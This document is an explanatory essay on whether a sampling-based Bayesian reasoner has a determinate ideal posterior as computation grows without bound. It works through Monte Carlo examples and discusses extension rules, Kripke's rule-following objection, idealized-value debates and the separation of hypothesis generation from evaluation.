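# Whether a sampling-based reasoner has a well-defined posterior under unlimited computation

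## What a sampling reasoner is and what its ideal posterior would be

A sampling reasoner forms its beliefs from a limited number of randomly generated hypotheses. Many models in cognitive science describe people this way. For example, a doctor thinks of two or three diseases, weighs them against the patient's symptoms and stops, although many other combinations of diseases could explain the symptoms. On these models, her judgement approximates the answer a much longer search would give. Her ideal posterior is the belief she would reach as her computation grows without bound, provided that there is exactly one such belief. Much of the literature assumes that there is, which is usually justified for the models it studies.

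### Bayes' rule and the sum nobody can finish

A hypothesis is a candidate account of how things are. Its prior is the probability a reasoner gives it before considering the evidence at hand, and its likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

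Here h is the hypothesis, d is the evidence, and the sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ in the reasoner's hypothesis space.

In a made-up example, a baker pulls a flat loaf from the oven and considers two explanations, that she kneaded the dough too little (A) or that the yeast was dead (B). Her priors are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. A flat loaf has probability 0.3 under A and 0.8 under B. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability of a flat loaf gives 0.12 for A and 0.48 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.60, gives posteriors of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

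The sum is trivial with two hypotheses but quickly becomes impractical to compute, because hypotheses about the world tend to be combinations of smaller parts. Six variables admit over 3 million possible causal structures, and ten objects can be sorted into groups in over 100,000 ways (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014, *One and Done?*). In a toy version of medical diagnosis (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017, *Where do hypotheses come from?*), a patient may have any combination of eight diseases, which makes 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses, and thirty diseases would make over a billion.

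### Sampling in place of summing

Monte Carlo methods replace the sum with a random sample. If a reasoner could draw each hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior probability, the fraction of draws that were h would estimate p(h | d) and converge to it as the number of draws N went to infinity. But drawing from the posterior seems to require knowing it first.

Gershman and Beck (2017), in *Complex Probabilistic Inference*, describe two common ways around this. In the first, importance sampling, the reasoner draws hypotheses from an easier distribution and weights each draw by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability of drawing it. This makes hypotheses that are drawn too often count for less. The method does badly when the easier distribution concentrates on improbable hypotheses, because the few draws that land on probable ones then carry nearly all the weight.

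Markov chain Monte Carlo takes the other way. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The reasoner holds a single hypothesis at a time and repeats three steps:

1. Propose: from the current hypothesis h, pick a candidate h′ at random, often one that resembles h.
2. Compare: multiply prior by likelihood for each of the two, and divide the candidate's product by the current hypothesis's product.
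3. Accept or stay: if this ratio is 1 or more, move to h′. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay at h and count h once more.

After N samples, the reasoner's probability for a hypothesis is the share of samples that fell on it. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for both hypotheses in step 2, so it cancels from their ratio and the reasoner never needs it. This procedure is the simplest form of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, in which a proposal from h to h′ is as likely as one from h′ to h. When the two proposals are not equally likely, the ratio includes an extra factor to correct for the difference.

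The baker can run this chain on her two explanations, always proposing the one she does not currently hold. From A, the ratio is 0.48/0.12 = 4, so she always moves to B. From B, it is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25, so she moves to A a quarter of the time and otherwise stays at B.

If a thousand such bakers start with 200 at A and 800 at B, then at the next step all 200 leave A and a quarter of the 800, also 200, leave B. Although 400 bakers have changed their minds, the totals are still 200 and 800. A stationary distribution of a random process is one that a further step leaves unchanged, and here it is the posterior, 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The acceptance rule in step 3 is designed to make the posterior stationary.

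It remains to see whether a baker who starts somewhere else ends up there. Write aₙ for the chance that she is at A after n steps. She can be at A next only by being at B now and accepting the move, so aₙ₊₁ = 0.25(1 − aₙ). Subtracting 0.2 from both sides gives aₙ₊₁ − 0.2 = −0.25(aₙ − 0.2): each step shrinks the distance from 0.2 to a quarter of what it was and flips its sign. If she starts at A, then

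aₙ = 0.2 + 0.8(−0.25)ⁿ

which runs 1, 0, 0.25, 0.19, 0.20. If she starts at B it runs 0, 0.25, 0.19, 0.20. Within four steps her starting point has almost no bearing on where she is.

The starting point affects her judgement for longer than it affects her position, because her judgement averages over all the samples, including the early ones. With ten samples, counting the start as the first, a baker who began at A will on average give A a probability of 0.26, and one who began at B will give it 0.18. With a hundred samples, the figures are 0.206 and 0.198. Psychologists like these models partly because short runs are biased toward the starting point, and people's estimates also lean toward the first value they met.

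### The standard claim, and what it takes as given

Dasgupta and colleagues state that with an infinite number of samples, different sampling algorithms become indistinguishable because they all converge to the ideal response. They reason that the prior and likelihood together completely determine the posterior. The posterior is therefore a property of the probability model, and the algorithm is only a way to compute it.

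One of their simulations illustrates the claim with a reasoner judging how probable it is that a gastrointestinal disease caused a patient's fever, nausea and fatigue. In a second version, the questioner adds that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer. This raises the prior of stomach cancer from 0.05 to 0.06 and makes the chain start there, although stomach cancer is an improbable explanation of these symptoms. A chain at an improbable hypothesis accepts most proposals, so it soon moves away, often to diseases outside the gut. In short runs, this lowers the judged probability of a gastrointestinal disease even though the new evidence slightly favours one. The drop disappears over runs of some thousands of samples, because the effect of the starting point vanishes in the limit and only the change of prior remains. The simulation is meant only as an illustration, since it has just 256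 hypotheses and a reasoner able to draw thousands of samples could have listed them all.

The modellers changed the prior of stomach cancer from 0.05 to 0.06. The chain uses the table of priors and likelihoods but doesn't change it or add a ninth disease. So the standard claim assumes that the hypothesis space, the prior and the likelihood are set before the first sample, and that sampling doesn't change them. It also assumes a suitable sampler, such as a chain that can reach any hypothesis from any other. Dasgupta and colleagues are explicit about the first assumption, introducing Bayes' rule as applying to "a complete set of hypotheses".

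This is not a problem for a statistician, because she writes down her model before running a sampler on it, whereas nobody has written down a person's model. If two samplers disagree after a long run, the statistician knows that one of them has a fault or needs longer.

The claim is useful in psychology because nobody yet knows which algorithm people use. The SAMPLING project, a research group at the University of Warwick, says that researchers have explained different biases with different algorithms, and that existing data do not distinguish between these algorithms. If all the candidates converge to the same limit, the ideal posterior does not depend on which one is right. But some candidates may not be samplers. Gershman and Beck point out that the psychological evidence may not separate sampling from variational methods, which search a restricted family of distributions for the one closest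 to the posterior. If the posterior prescribed by Bayes' rule lies outside that family, a person who reasons this way would settle on a different distribution even with unlimited time.

### Why people seem to stop early

This matters partly because, as Vul and colleagues argue, people's ordinary judgements are not already close to the limit, and stopping early is sensible. In one set of data they discuss, over a hundred people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test items. The averaged answers matched a Bayesian model that weighs every possible sorting rule, but the individual patterns of answers did not. It looked as though each person had picked one or a few rules, with more people picking the better-supported ones.

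They use a calculation to defend deciding from a few samples. Suppose a reasoner must choose between two actions, one of which is correct with posterior probability p, and she draws k samples and goes with the majority. If p is equally likely to take any value, a blind guess is right half the time and a choice based on the full posterior is right 75 per cent of the time. By their formula, one sample gives 67 per cent and three samples give 70. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Samples also take time that could go to further decisions. If a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, drawing a single sample is the best policy whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. If wrong choices carry no penalty, drawing no samples can be best.

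The calculation treats time as the only drawback of taking more samples and assumes that the reasoner can draw directly from her posterior, so it is not evidence that she has one. It does make small samples unsurprising, and the variability of human judgement is consistent with people using them. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the noise in people's judgements may come from thinking itself rather than from the senses or the act of responding. They also report that this noise is correlated over long stretches, a pattern that a chain of dependent samples can produce.

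### Reasoners without a fixed model

If people ordinarily stop after a few samples, their ideal posterior is far from anything they actually compute, which raises the question of what determines it. Dasgupta and colleagues open their paper with Johannes Kepler, who tried circles and then an oval for the orbits of the planets, and took another seven years to try an ellipse. They describe his difficulty as a failure to generate the right hypothesis. On their model, the ellipse was in his hypothesis space all along and had a prior probability, but the chain had not yet reached it. This view has some merit, because people readily form new hypotheses by combining familiar parts, and rules of combination can define a space that nobody has listed. But it is at least as natural to say that Kepler had no opinion about the ellipse before he thought of it, and that the thought changed what he found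 plausible elsewhere. For a reasoner like that, the three things the standard claim holds fixed are partly products of the reasoning, so the convergence result does not apply.

The answer matters for judging manipulation because, under one kind of test, an influence is manipulative when it moves a person's belief away from her ideal posterior. If she has no ideal posterior, or has several, that test has no definite standard.

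To call an ideal posterior well defined is to make four demands of it:

1. A limit exists. As the budget N (the amount of computation the reasoner spends, usually counted in samples) grows, her beliefs settle down. The baker's settle at 0.2 and 0.8; another reasoner's might swing back and forth for ever.
2. The limit is the same on every run. Chance enters at every step, and two runs of one reasoner on the same evidence have to end in the same belief. When early random steps or early suggestions alter the long-run result, there is path dependence.
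3. The limit is the same under every reasonable extension rule, meaning a statement of what stays fixed and what grows when the budget goes up. "Unlimited computation" could give the baker more steps between her two explanations. It could also give her time to think of a third, say that her flour was old, and then 0.2 and 0.8 need no longer be where she ends.
4. Facts about the person fix the limit. A theorist can always write down a prior and compute a posterior from it, but that posterior belongs to the person only if something in her makes that prior hers.

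Researchers have proposed candidates for the facts that the fourth demand requires. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2024) suppose that people build an internal model with a posterior over fine-grained hypotheses, and that they sample from this posterior because they cannot compute it. The relevant fact would then be the internal model. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard ties a person's probabilities to her propensity to draw samples from generative models that she represents internally. A generative model is a recipe for producing possible observations from hidden causes. Both proposals locate the prior in the person, but neither, as stated, determines her prior for a hypothesis that her present model cannot produce.

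## Stating what is held fixed while computation grows

A statistician rarely has to state an extension rule, because giving her sampling program more computation just means drawing more samples. A person with more computation could take more steps of thought, hold more hypotheses in mind at once, live longer, search more cleverly or acquire new concepts. These changes may lead to different beliefs, so "what this person would believe with unlimited computation" has no definite meaning until someone chooses among them.

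### Rules that disagree about one reasoner

Take the baker again, with prior times likelihood at 0.12 for too little kneading (A) and 0.48 for dead yeast (B). Suppose that she no longer runs a chain. She draws explanations from memory, A and B are equally likely to come up on each draw, and she can hold only two draws at a time. She then weighs what she holds by prior times likelihood. A quarter of the time both draws are A, and she is certain of A. A quarter of the time both are B, and she gives A nothing. In the remaining half she has one of each and gives A 0.2. Her average judgement is

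0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.35

If she has unlimited time but the same memory, she can repeat this forever and keep a running average, which converges to 0.35. If her memory grows instead, the average falls to 0.29 with three draws and approaches 0.2 as the number of draws increases.

Time and memory also have different effects in models of reading. Icard discusses a model by Levy and colleagues in which a reader keeps a small set of weighted interpretations of a sentence and updates the set at each word. The sentence "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped" makes sense only if someone brought the woman the sandwich. That interpretation looks improbable until the last word, so a reader who keeps few interpretations may have dropped it by then and have to start again. More memory makes this loss less likely, whereas more time with the same memory allows more attempts,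 each with the same chance of failure.

The convergence theorems concern a different rule, which only adds steps of her present procedure. It requires the fewest new assumptions about her psychology, since she already takes steps of this kind. But it also preserves any defects in the procedure. If the baker moved from B to A half the time, instead of the quarter of the time that the acceptance rule prescribes, more steps would bring her closer to the wrong limit.

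At the other extreme, a rule can let her form new concepts, such as old flour. Such a rule fits what people usually mean by thinking something through, but it does little to determine what posterior she ends up with, because the example includes no prior for old flour.

| What grows | What stays fixed | The baker's long-run probability for A | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of her chain | Her explanations and her chances of moving between them | 0.2 | Keeps any defect in the steps |
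| Episodes of recall | A memory for two draws | 0.35 | The limit depends on how small her memory is |
| Draws held at once | Her explanations, priors and likelihoods | 0.2 | Assumes that she has a definite prior |
| Power to form concepts | Whatever guides her in forming them | None follows | Her present habits may not settle what she would do |

Someone who really thought about a loaf of bread for a hundred years would get bored, forget her earlier conclusions and perhaps stop caring about bread. Even the simplest rule, which adds reasoning steps and leaves out boredom, keeps some of her present dispositions and discards others, and that selection needs a justification.

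### Dispositions to sample

Icard's theory of subjective probability suggests holding fixed the dispositions that produce the reasoner's samples. The philosopher Frank Ramsey identified a degree of belief with the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) keeps Ramsey's idea that the strength of a belief is a causal property, but replaces the propensity to act with an internal model's propensity to produce an outcome when it runs.

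His example is a small network that represents what a room contains. It has five nodes (chair, lamp, window, stove and sink) and a weight on each of the ten links between them. The network repeatedly picks a node at random, adds up the weights from the other nodes that are on, and switches the node on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sum)). If only one other node is on, a weight of 1.1 gives a probability of 0.75 and a weight of −1.1 gives 0.25. To ask about rooms with a window and a lamp, one holds those two nodes on and lets the others keep updating. In the long run the chair is on 81 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when the stove and sink are held on instead. The ten weights determine the probabilities of 32 possible rooms and the answers to 80 conditional questions, although the network stores none of these numbers.

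Sanborn and Chater (2016), in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, argue that the brain is a Bayesian sampler that need not represent or calculate probabilities. It conforms to the laws of probability only with infinitely many samples, and with few samples it makes familiar errors, such as judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. Chater, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic biases meet the Bayesian brain*, make the same claim and say the samples come from memory or mental simulation. Icard, by contrast, would say that the mechanism represents the probabilities implicitly. On either view, the brain holds no explicit list of probabilities that could determine the ideal posterior. The posterior has to be defined by what the sampler would do over a long run, so Sanborn and Chater need an extension rule at least as much as anyone.

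On Icard's account, extra samples improve a person's estimate of the probabilities in her model without changing those probabilities. The estimate also depends on how long the chain runs before each sample. Icard notes that early states depend on the starting point, so one must specify how many updates to run before the current state counts as a sample. If the baker always starts her chain at A and reports where she is after two steps, even infinitely many reports will give A a probability of 0.25 rather than 0.2. For her estimate to converge on the model's probabilities, both the number of samples and the number of steps before each sample have to grow.

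Deciding which propensities count as beliefs is harder. A hiker who sees a snake thinks first that it might be dangerous, even if she would agree on reflection that dangerous snakes are rare there. Lieder and colleagues, whose work Icard discusses, propose that people sample extreme outcomes far more often than their probability warrants, so that they don't overlook them. They estimate that someone deciding whether to text while driving would need 700 million samples at the true frequency for an even chance of imagining a disaster. Someone who sampled extreme outcomes more heavily would imagine a disaster more than 99 per cent of the time.

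Icard asks of this proposal, "Overweighted with respect to what?" If a person's probabilities are her sampling propensities, there is no separate probability against which the samples could be overweighted. He is inclined to accept this and say that the frightened hiker's mind does treat the danger as probable, since she acts on it. But he also imagines someone who keeps picturing the snake reciting Shakespeare's sonnets. That image presumably does not guide what she does, so not everything that comes to mind can count toward her probabilities. A hypothesis might also come up twice as often only because it has two names. The account therefore needs a way to select the relevant propensities before anyone extends them.

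The selected propensities can still conflict. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people judged words ending in "ing" to be more common than words whose second-last letter is n, although every "ing" word has n as its second-last letter. Icard suggests, as a possible explanation, that people search memory separately for each question and that "ing" words are easier to recall. If so, more samples would not remove the conflict, because the two searches draw on different pools and each would converge to its own answer. Icard accepts that subjective probabilities of this kind vary with context and framing. The dispositional account can therefore supply a limit for each question as the person takes it up, but these limits need not form a coherent set of beliefs.

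Icard also does not offer his account as an ideal. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished psychological probabilities, which one can infer from a person's behaviour, from those she holds after using probability theory and mature judgement to make them consistent. Icard's account concerns roughly the psychological kind, whereas a person's ideal posterior sounds closer to the second kind. Defining that posterior would require a rule that extends her capacity to correct herself as well as her capacity to sample.

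### The ideal as part of the task

Most Bayesian modellers avoid this difficulty by specifying the problem a person is solving before describing how the person solves it. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level gives the procedure, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry it out. On this scheme, the posterior belongs to the computational level and sampling to the algorithmic level. The choice of extension rule then hardly matters, because the modeller has already stated the target and any sampler that converges elsewhere is a bad one.

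Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) defend Bayesian models as teleological explanations, which account for why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another. Such an explanation can succeed even if no brain carries out the calculation. It is therefore a good way to justify a model of perception, where everybody faces much the same problem and the environment supplies the statistics.

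Defining the ideal posterior by the task is a weaker way to find out what a particular person would believe with unlimited computation. In one line of research, people predict how long someone will live from the person's present age. A modeller can use the actual distribution of lifespans as the prior, and people's predictions are surprisingly sensitive to distributions of this sort. But some people are misinformed, and the ideal for them is still computed from figures they have never seen and could not learn by thinking more. If the modeller puts their mistaken figures into the prior instead, the ideal again depends on facts about the people, and she needs an account of which facts matter.

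The modeller also has to choose how to describe the task. One modeller might give a doctor eight possible diseases and another thirty, and both could defend their choice as a description of diagnosis. A realist could answer that the right description is the one the doctor's brain implements. Rahnev (2019), in *The Bayesian brain*, argues that the label "Bayesian brain" should be kept for this realist view, and that there is no evidence for it. That verdict is severe, given the patterns of variability that sampling models explain, but those patterns are much stronger evidence for a kind of mechanism than for a particular list of thirty diseases.

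### Interpreting the person as a whole

David Lewis and Donald Davidson offered a way to attribute probabilities to a person without finding them in her head. An interpreter looks at everything she does and assigns the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of it, assuming that she acts to get what she wants. Once the interpreter has assigned a coherent prior, Bayes' rule gives the ideal posterior, so the interpreter doesn't have to imagine her mind with more computing power.

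This handles the hiker better than the sampling account does. She jumps when she sees the snake, but she also books a second holiday on the same trail, lets her children walk ahead and laughs at herself afterwards. Her behaviour as a whole makes most sense if she believes that snakes there are mostly harmless and the jump was a slip. The interpreter can use her corrections to decide which dispositions express her beliefs, so the extension rule no longer has to preserve every defect in her reasoning.

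One problem with this position is that the best interpretation may not be unique. A strong belief with a mild desire can lead to much the same choices as a weaker belief with a stronger desire. When a person ranks "A and B" as more probable than A, no probability function agrees with her ranking, so the interpreter must decide which of her answers to overrule. Icard classifies the position as non-realist because the probabilities need not play a causal role in what the person does. A defender can reply that having several good interpretations is harmless as long as they all give nearly the same posterior. They probably do for a familiar question, such as why a loaf is flat, but an interpreter has little to work from when the person has said and done almost nothing that bears on a hypothesis.

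### Kripke's objection to the enlarged brain

Saul Kripke attacked the appeal to idealized dispositions in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His argument is about meaning, but it bears on any claim about what someone would do with unlimited capacity. He imagines a person who has only added numbers smaller than 57 and now answers "125" to "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125, and not 5, the answer that accords with what she meant.

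Kripke objects to the natural reply, that she was disposed to answer 125, because her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to read in her lifetime, so her dispositions fit both addition and countless functions that differ from it only for such numbers. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and we can't call these mistakes without already knowing which function she meant.

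The defender then says that she would give the sum if her brain were large enough and her life long enough. Kripke answers that, taken literally, this is a claim about what would happen if someone packed a skull with extra brain matter, and nobody knows what would happen. She might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. If the defender instead stipulates that the enlarged person keeps her powers of reasoning and carries out her original intention, that person does give the sum, but only because the defender has assumed that the original intention was to add, which was the fact in dispute.

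A sampling reasoner can face the same problem over quite modest budgets. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people do not report the raw share of their samples but pull it towards one half, as is sensible when samples are few. Suppose that a woman always draws ten samples, two of which favour A, and that she reports 0.25 instead of 0.2. Two descriptions fit her:

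1. She adds one imaginary sample for A and one against, so she reports (2 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.25.
2. She moves a sixth of the way from the raw share to one half, so she reports 0.2 + 0.3/6 = 0.25.

With ten samples the two descriptions agree, whatever the samples are. If the share favouring A stays at 0.2 as the number of samples grows, the first approaches 0.2 while the second stays at 0.25. We cannot tell from her behaviour so far which limit is hers, because she has never drawn more than ten samples. Saying that with a larger brain she would add imaginary samples, because that is the sensible method, assumes that she was already following that method.

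### What the replies rescue

Jerry Fodor, in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), replied that science routinely idealizes in this way. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no space and do not attract one another. Physicists use the law even though nobody knows what the world would be like if molecules were really like that. By the same reasoning, a psychologist can say what an unlimited reasoner would conclude without predicting how a monstrous brain would behave.

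The comparison helps, but physicists also know that real gases come closer to the law as their density falls, and they have a separate theory of why dense gases depart from it. A psychologist who treats small budgets as a disturbance needs similar evidence, and she can get some of it by varying the budget. Icard reports that Vul and colleagues compared studies from several decades and found that when more was at stake, people's choices looked as if they rested on more samples. So the budget seems to be a real quantity that people adjust. An experimenter could test the woman who reports 0.25 by inducing her to draw forty samples. Her reports should then average about 0.21 under the first description and 0.25 under the second. This would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who can always place the divergence beyond the largest budget anyone has observed. But it would put the hypothesis in the same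 position as other scientific extrapolations, which is enough for most purposes in psychology.

Jared Warren's reply in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) constructs long calculations from short steps. Someone who adds on paper needs only to add two digits and a possible carry, which makes 200 cases, and she has actual dispositions for all of them. She also has a disposition to move to the next column. Together these dispositions determine the answer to a sum of any length, including sums she would not live to finish. Kripke had considered explaining addition by a simpler procedure and objected that the sceptic can reinterpret that procedure too. But all 200 cases are within her reach, so a rival rule can differ from addition only in how the steps repeat, for instance by changing after the thousandth column. Someone who attends only to the present column has nothing that would trigger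 that change.

A Markov chain suits this reply well. If the baker leaves A with probability a at each step and leaves B with probability b, her long-run share of time at A is b/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, this is 0.2. Both a and b describe what she is disposed to do at her next step, with the brain she has. We need to know only that her next step depends on which explanation she now holds and not on how long she has been thinking, so we don't need to know what she would be like after a million steps.

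People's thinking depends somewhat on how long they have been at it, because they tire and remember, so treating the steps as constant is still an idealization, though a modest one when those effects are small. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of error. If the baker leaves B half the time because an image of slack dough keeps distracting her, the formula gives A 0.5/1.5, or one third. Her step dispositions alone can't show whether this is her ideal posterior or a distorted version of it. To tell, we need her corrections, as the interpreter uses them, or some reason to think that her prior and likelihood differ from her habits of moving between A and B.

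Composition fails altogether when the rule lets her form new concepts. The baker has no present disposition to move between the dead-yeast hypothesis and one she cannot yet formulate, so her existing steps cannot compose into the extended judgement. She may have general dispositions to invent concepts, and perhaps these compose when the new concepts combine familiar ideas. But when a new concept would change how she classifies loaves, Kripke's dilemma returns: either nobody knows what she would do with it, or the description of the enlarged baker already includes the answer.

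### The fully informed self in ethics

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about values. Some hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asked how one person could be fully informed about all the lives open to her. Descriptions may not convey what a life is like to live. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones, and someone who remembers a hundred lives cannot know what it is like to live one of them without knowing the others. Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, added that how information affects someone depends on her character. If a person is changed enough to appreciate every possible life, her preferences may no longer have any authority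 over the original person.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, extends these doubts to the procedure of idealization. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines for reasons the ordinary Carlsmith cannot grasp. Full information may not settle whether the larger mind has seen something precious or gone wrong, because the order in which someone reads books and has experiences could change the values she ends up with. Her present attitudes may not settle it either, since she may be torn about which kind of reflection to trust. And if the idealized self chooses the procedure, almost any procedure can pass, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith allows that many procedures might agree on a good deal, enough to rule out torturing cats,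 for example, but he doubts that they single out one authoritative set of values.

Carlsmith himself notes a difference when this is applied to beliefs. If an orator persuades someone that two plus two is five, she is wrong whatever she now thinks of the orator, because there is a fact to be wrong about. Having such a fact helps with arithmetic, where unlimited computation should find the answer. It helps less with the loaf. The yeast was either dead or not, but the baker gets no new evidence about it when only her computation budget grows. With more computation, she can work out what her evidence supports given her prior, but the condition of the yeast does not determine whether that prior should have been 0.4 or 0.6. One could rank priors by their accuracy over thousands of loaves, but that would identify the best prior for the task, which is not necessarily hers.

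Sobel's worry about order does not apply if the model stays fixed. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors, as long as each likelihood is conditioned on the evidence already used. The baker can consider the flat loaf before or after the smell of the dough and reach the same posterior. She can also take another step of her present chain without becoming a different person, so Rosati's objection barely applies to the rule that only adds steps.

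Both objections apply again when concepts grow. A course in cereal chemistry would give the baker new hypotheses and might also change her view of what counts as a good explanation of a flat loaf. A year with an old village baker might change that view in a different way. Whichever education she had, she could regard it as the one that taught her to understand the problem properly. Her new opinion of the loaf might well be better than her current one, but we would need a further argument to show that either possible opinion was already implicit in her before she studied.

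## Separating the prior from the process that generates hypotheses

Even if the baker never studies cereal chemistry, her ideal posterior depends on her prior, which nobody can observe directly. Observers see only her judgements, which reflect both how plausible she finds an explanation and how easily it comes to mind. The two can differ. A doctor who watched a documentary about scurvy last night may think of scurvy as soon as a tired patient walks in, yet still consider it very improbable. The prior probability of a hypothesis h is p(h), and its generation probability q(h) is the chance that it comes to mind. The doctor has a well-defined ideal posterior only if there is a fact about whether unlimited thought would remove the influence of q(h), and her ordinary judgements may not reveal that fact.

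### Generating a few hypotheses and evaluating them

Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, start from the finding that thinking of a suitable hypothesis is often one of the hardest parts of a problem. Exact Bayesian updating requires a learner to have every relevant hypothesis at hand, so they study a learner who has only a few. Their Generate-Evaluate algorithm has two steps:

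1. Generate: draw a collection of hypotheses H* at random. In the case they analyse, the draws are independent and each produces h with probability q(h).
2. Evaluate: apply Bayes' rule with the sum in the denominator running only over H*. Every hypothesis outside H* gets zero.

To find out what this learner computes, they treat her as an importance sampler, for whom the correct weight of a draw is its target probability divided by the probability of drawing it. She draws from q(h) and weights each draw by p(d | h) p(h). These are the correct weights if the target divided by q(h) is proportional to p(d | h) p(h), so the target must be

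p(d | h) p(h) q(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′) q(h′)

This is the posterior of a Bayesian whose prior is proportional to p(h)q(h). The learner's behaviour therefore still looks Bayesian, but an experimenter who infers a prior from it will recover one that combines how plausible each hypothesis is with how easily the learner generates it. To reach the posterior for p(h) alone, the learner would have to divide each weight by q(h), which requires knowing how likely she is to think of each hypothesis.

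Bonawitz and Griffiths warn that priming someone, which means bringing an idea to her attention through a seemingly unrelated cue, changes q(h) but may leave p(h) unchanged. An experimenter who ignores how hypotheses are generated would then have to attribute different priors to the same person in two settings that differ only in what comes to mind.

The product p(h)q(h) describes the learner after many draws. If she makes a single draw, she is certain of whatever she drew, so her average belief in h is q(h), regardless of her prior and the evidence. The prior has no influence until she has two hypotheses to compare. If people often decide after one or two samples, as Vul and colleagues argue, then a prior inferred from their judgements could mostly reflect which hypotheses they tend to think of.

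### The experiment with blocks

Bonawitz and Griffiths tested whether generating hypotheses and evaluating them are separable in people, using 40 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. Each student first read a short story, seemingly from another survey, in which teachers try to predict which of two children will win a game. In the strong-prime version, the teachers succeed once they line the children up by height. In the neutral version, they line them up by shirt colour. The students then saw blue blocks, some of which lit up when they interacted with others. The hidden rule was a ranking by strength, with stronger blocks lighting weaker ones. The students predicted the results of new pairings, described the rule in their own words, and then rated four supplied explanations from 1 to 7, one of which was the correct ranking.

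After the strong prime, 65 per cent of the students produced the correct rule, compared with 35 per cent after the neutral one. The strongly primed group also made better predictions. But when the experimenters supplied the correct rule, the two groups rated it about equally, at 5.3 after the strong prime and 5.6 after the neutral one. Both groups rated the wrong explanations at around 3. Bonawitz and Griffiths take this to mean that the prime changed q(h) without changing p(h).

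The study is too small to establish all of this. The percentages correspond to 13 of 20 students and 7 of 20, a difference with p = .058, and Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about .11. The improvement in predictions (p < .01) is better evidence that the prime affected generation. The claim that the prime did not change the prior rests on finding no difference in ratings. The reported test implies a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the study could have missed a one-point increase caused by the prime.

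The ratings were also a weak test of the prior, because only the correct rule fitted all the evidence. If the evidence favours the ranking by 100 to 1, doubling its prior from 0.2 to 0.4 moves its posterior only from 0.96 to 0.985, which would hardly show on a seven-point scale. Ambiguous evidence would have made a change in the prior easier to detect.

Students who never found the rule gave it an average rating of 4.9 once they saw it, compared with 3.3 for the wrong explanations. So a person's failure to think of a hypothesis is poor evidence that she finds it implausible. However, the experiment does not measure p(h) or q(h), and it does not show how the students would have weighed an idea that occurred to them repeatedly.

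### Whether a repeated thought counts twice

The learner's limit depends on whether she keeps duplicate hypotheses. Bonawitz and Griffiths mention in a footnote that H* must be a multiset, a collection that can contain the same hypothesis more than once. A hypothesis that came to mind three times then enters the sum three times. If the learner keeps only one copy of each hypothesis, her limit no longer contains the product p(h)q(h). With enough draws, she holds every hypothesis that has any chance of coming to mind, and Bayes' rule within H* becomes Bayes' rule over the whole space with her original prior. Generation probability then affects only how long this takes.

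Consider an invented case in which two explanations, A and B, fit the evidence equally well. The prior is p(A) = 0.2 and p(B) = 0.8, but A comes to mind much more easily, with q(A) = 0.9 and q(B) = 0.1. A reasoner who counts duplicates ends up at

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.26 = 0.69

for A, while one who drops them ends up at 0.20.

After one draw, both reasoners are certain of the hypothesis they drew, so they give A an average probability of 0.90. After two draws, they hold A twice with probability 0.81, one of each with probability 0.18 and B twice with probability 0.01. Counting duplicates makes no difference yet, because a reasoner who has drawn A twice has no other hypothesis to compare it with. Both therefore give A an average probability of 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.846. After three draws, if they hold A, A and B, the reasoner who counts duplicates gives A a probability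 of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third, and the other gives it 0.2.

| Draws | Average belief in A, counting duplicates | Average belief in A, dropping duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| 3 | 0.813 | 0.783 |
| 10 | 0.738 | 0.479 |
| No limit | 0.692 | 0.200 |

If a woman never makes more than two draws, both columns fit every conclusion she has ever reached. Her behaviour on a small budget therefore cannot determine which limit is hers, even if we adopt the simple extension rule that only adds draws. A disposition she already has might determine it, such as keeping a mental tally or feeling surer of an idea when it returns. If she has no such disposition, her ideal posterior is undefined until someone else decides how she should treat repeats.

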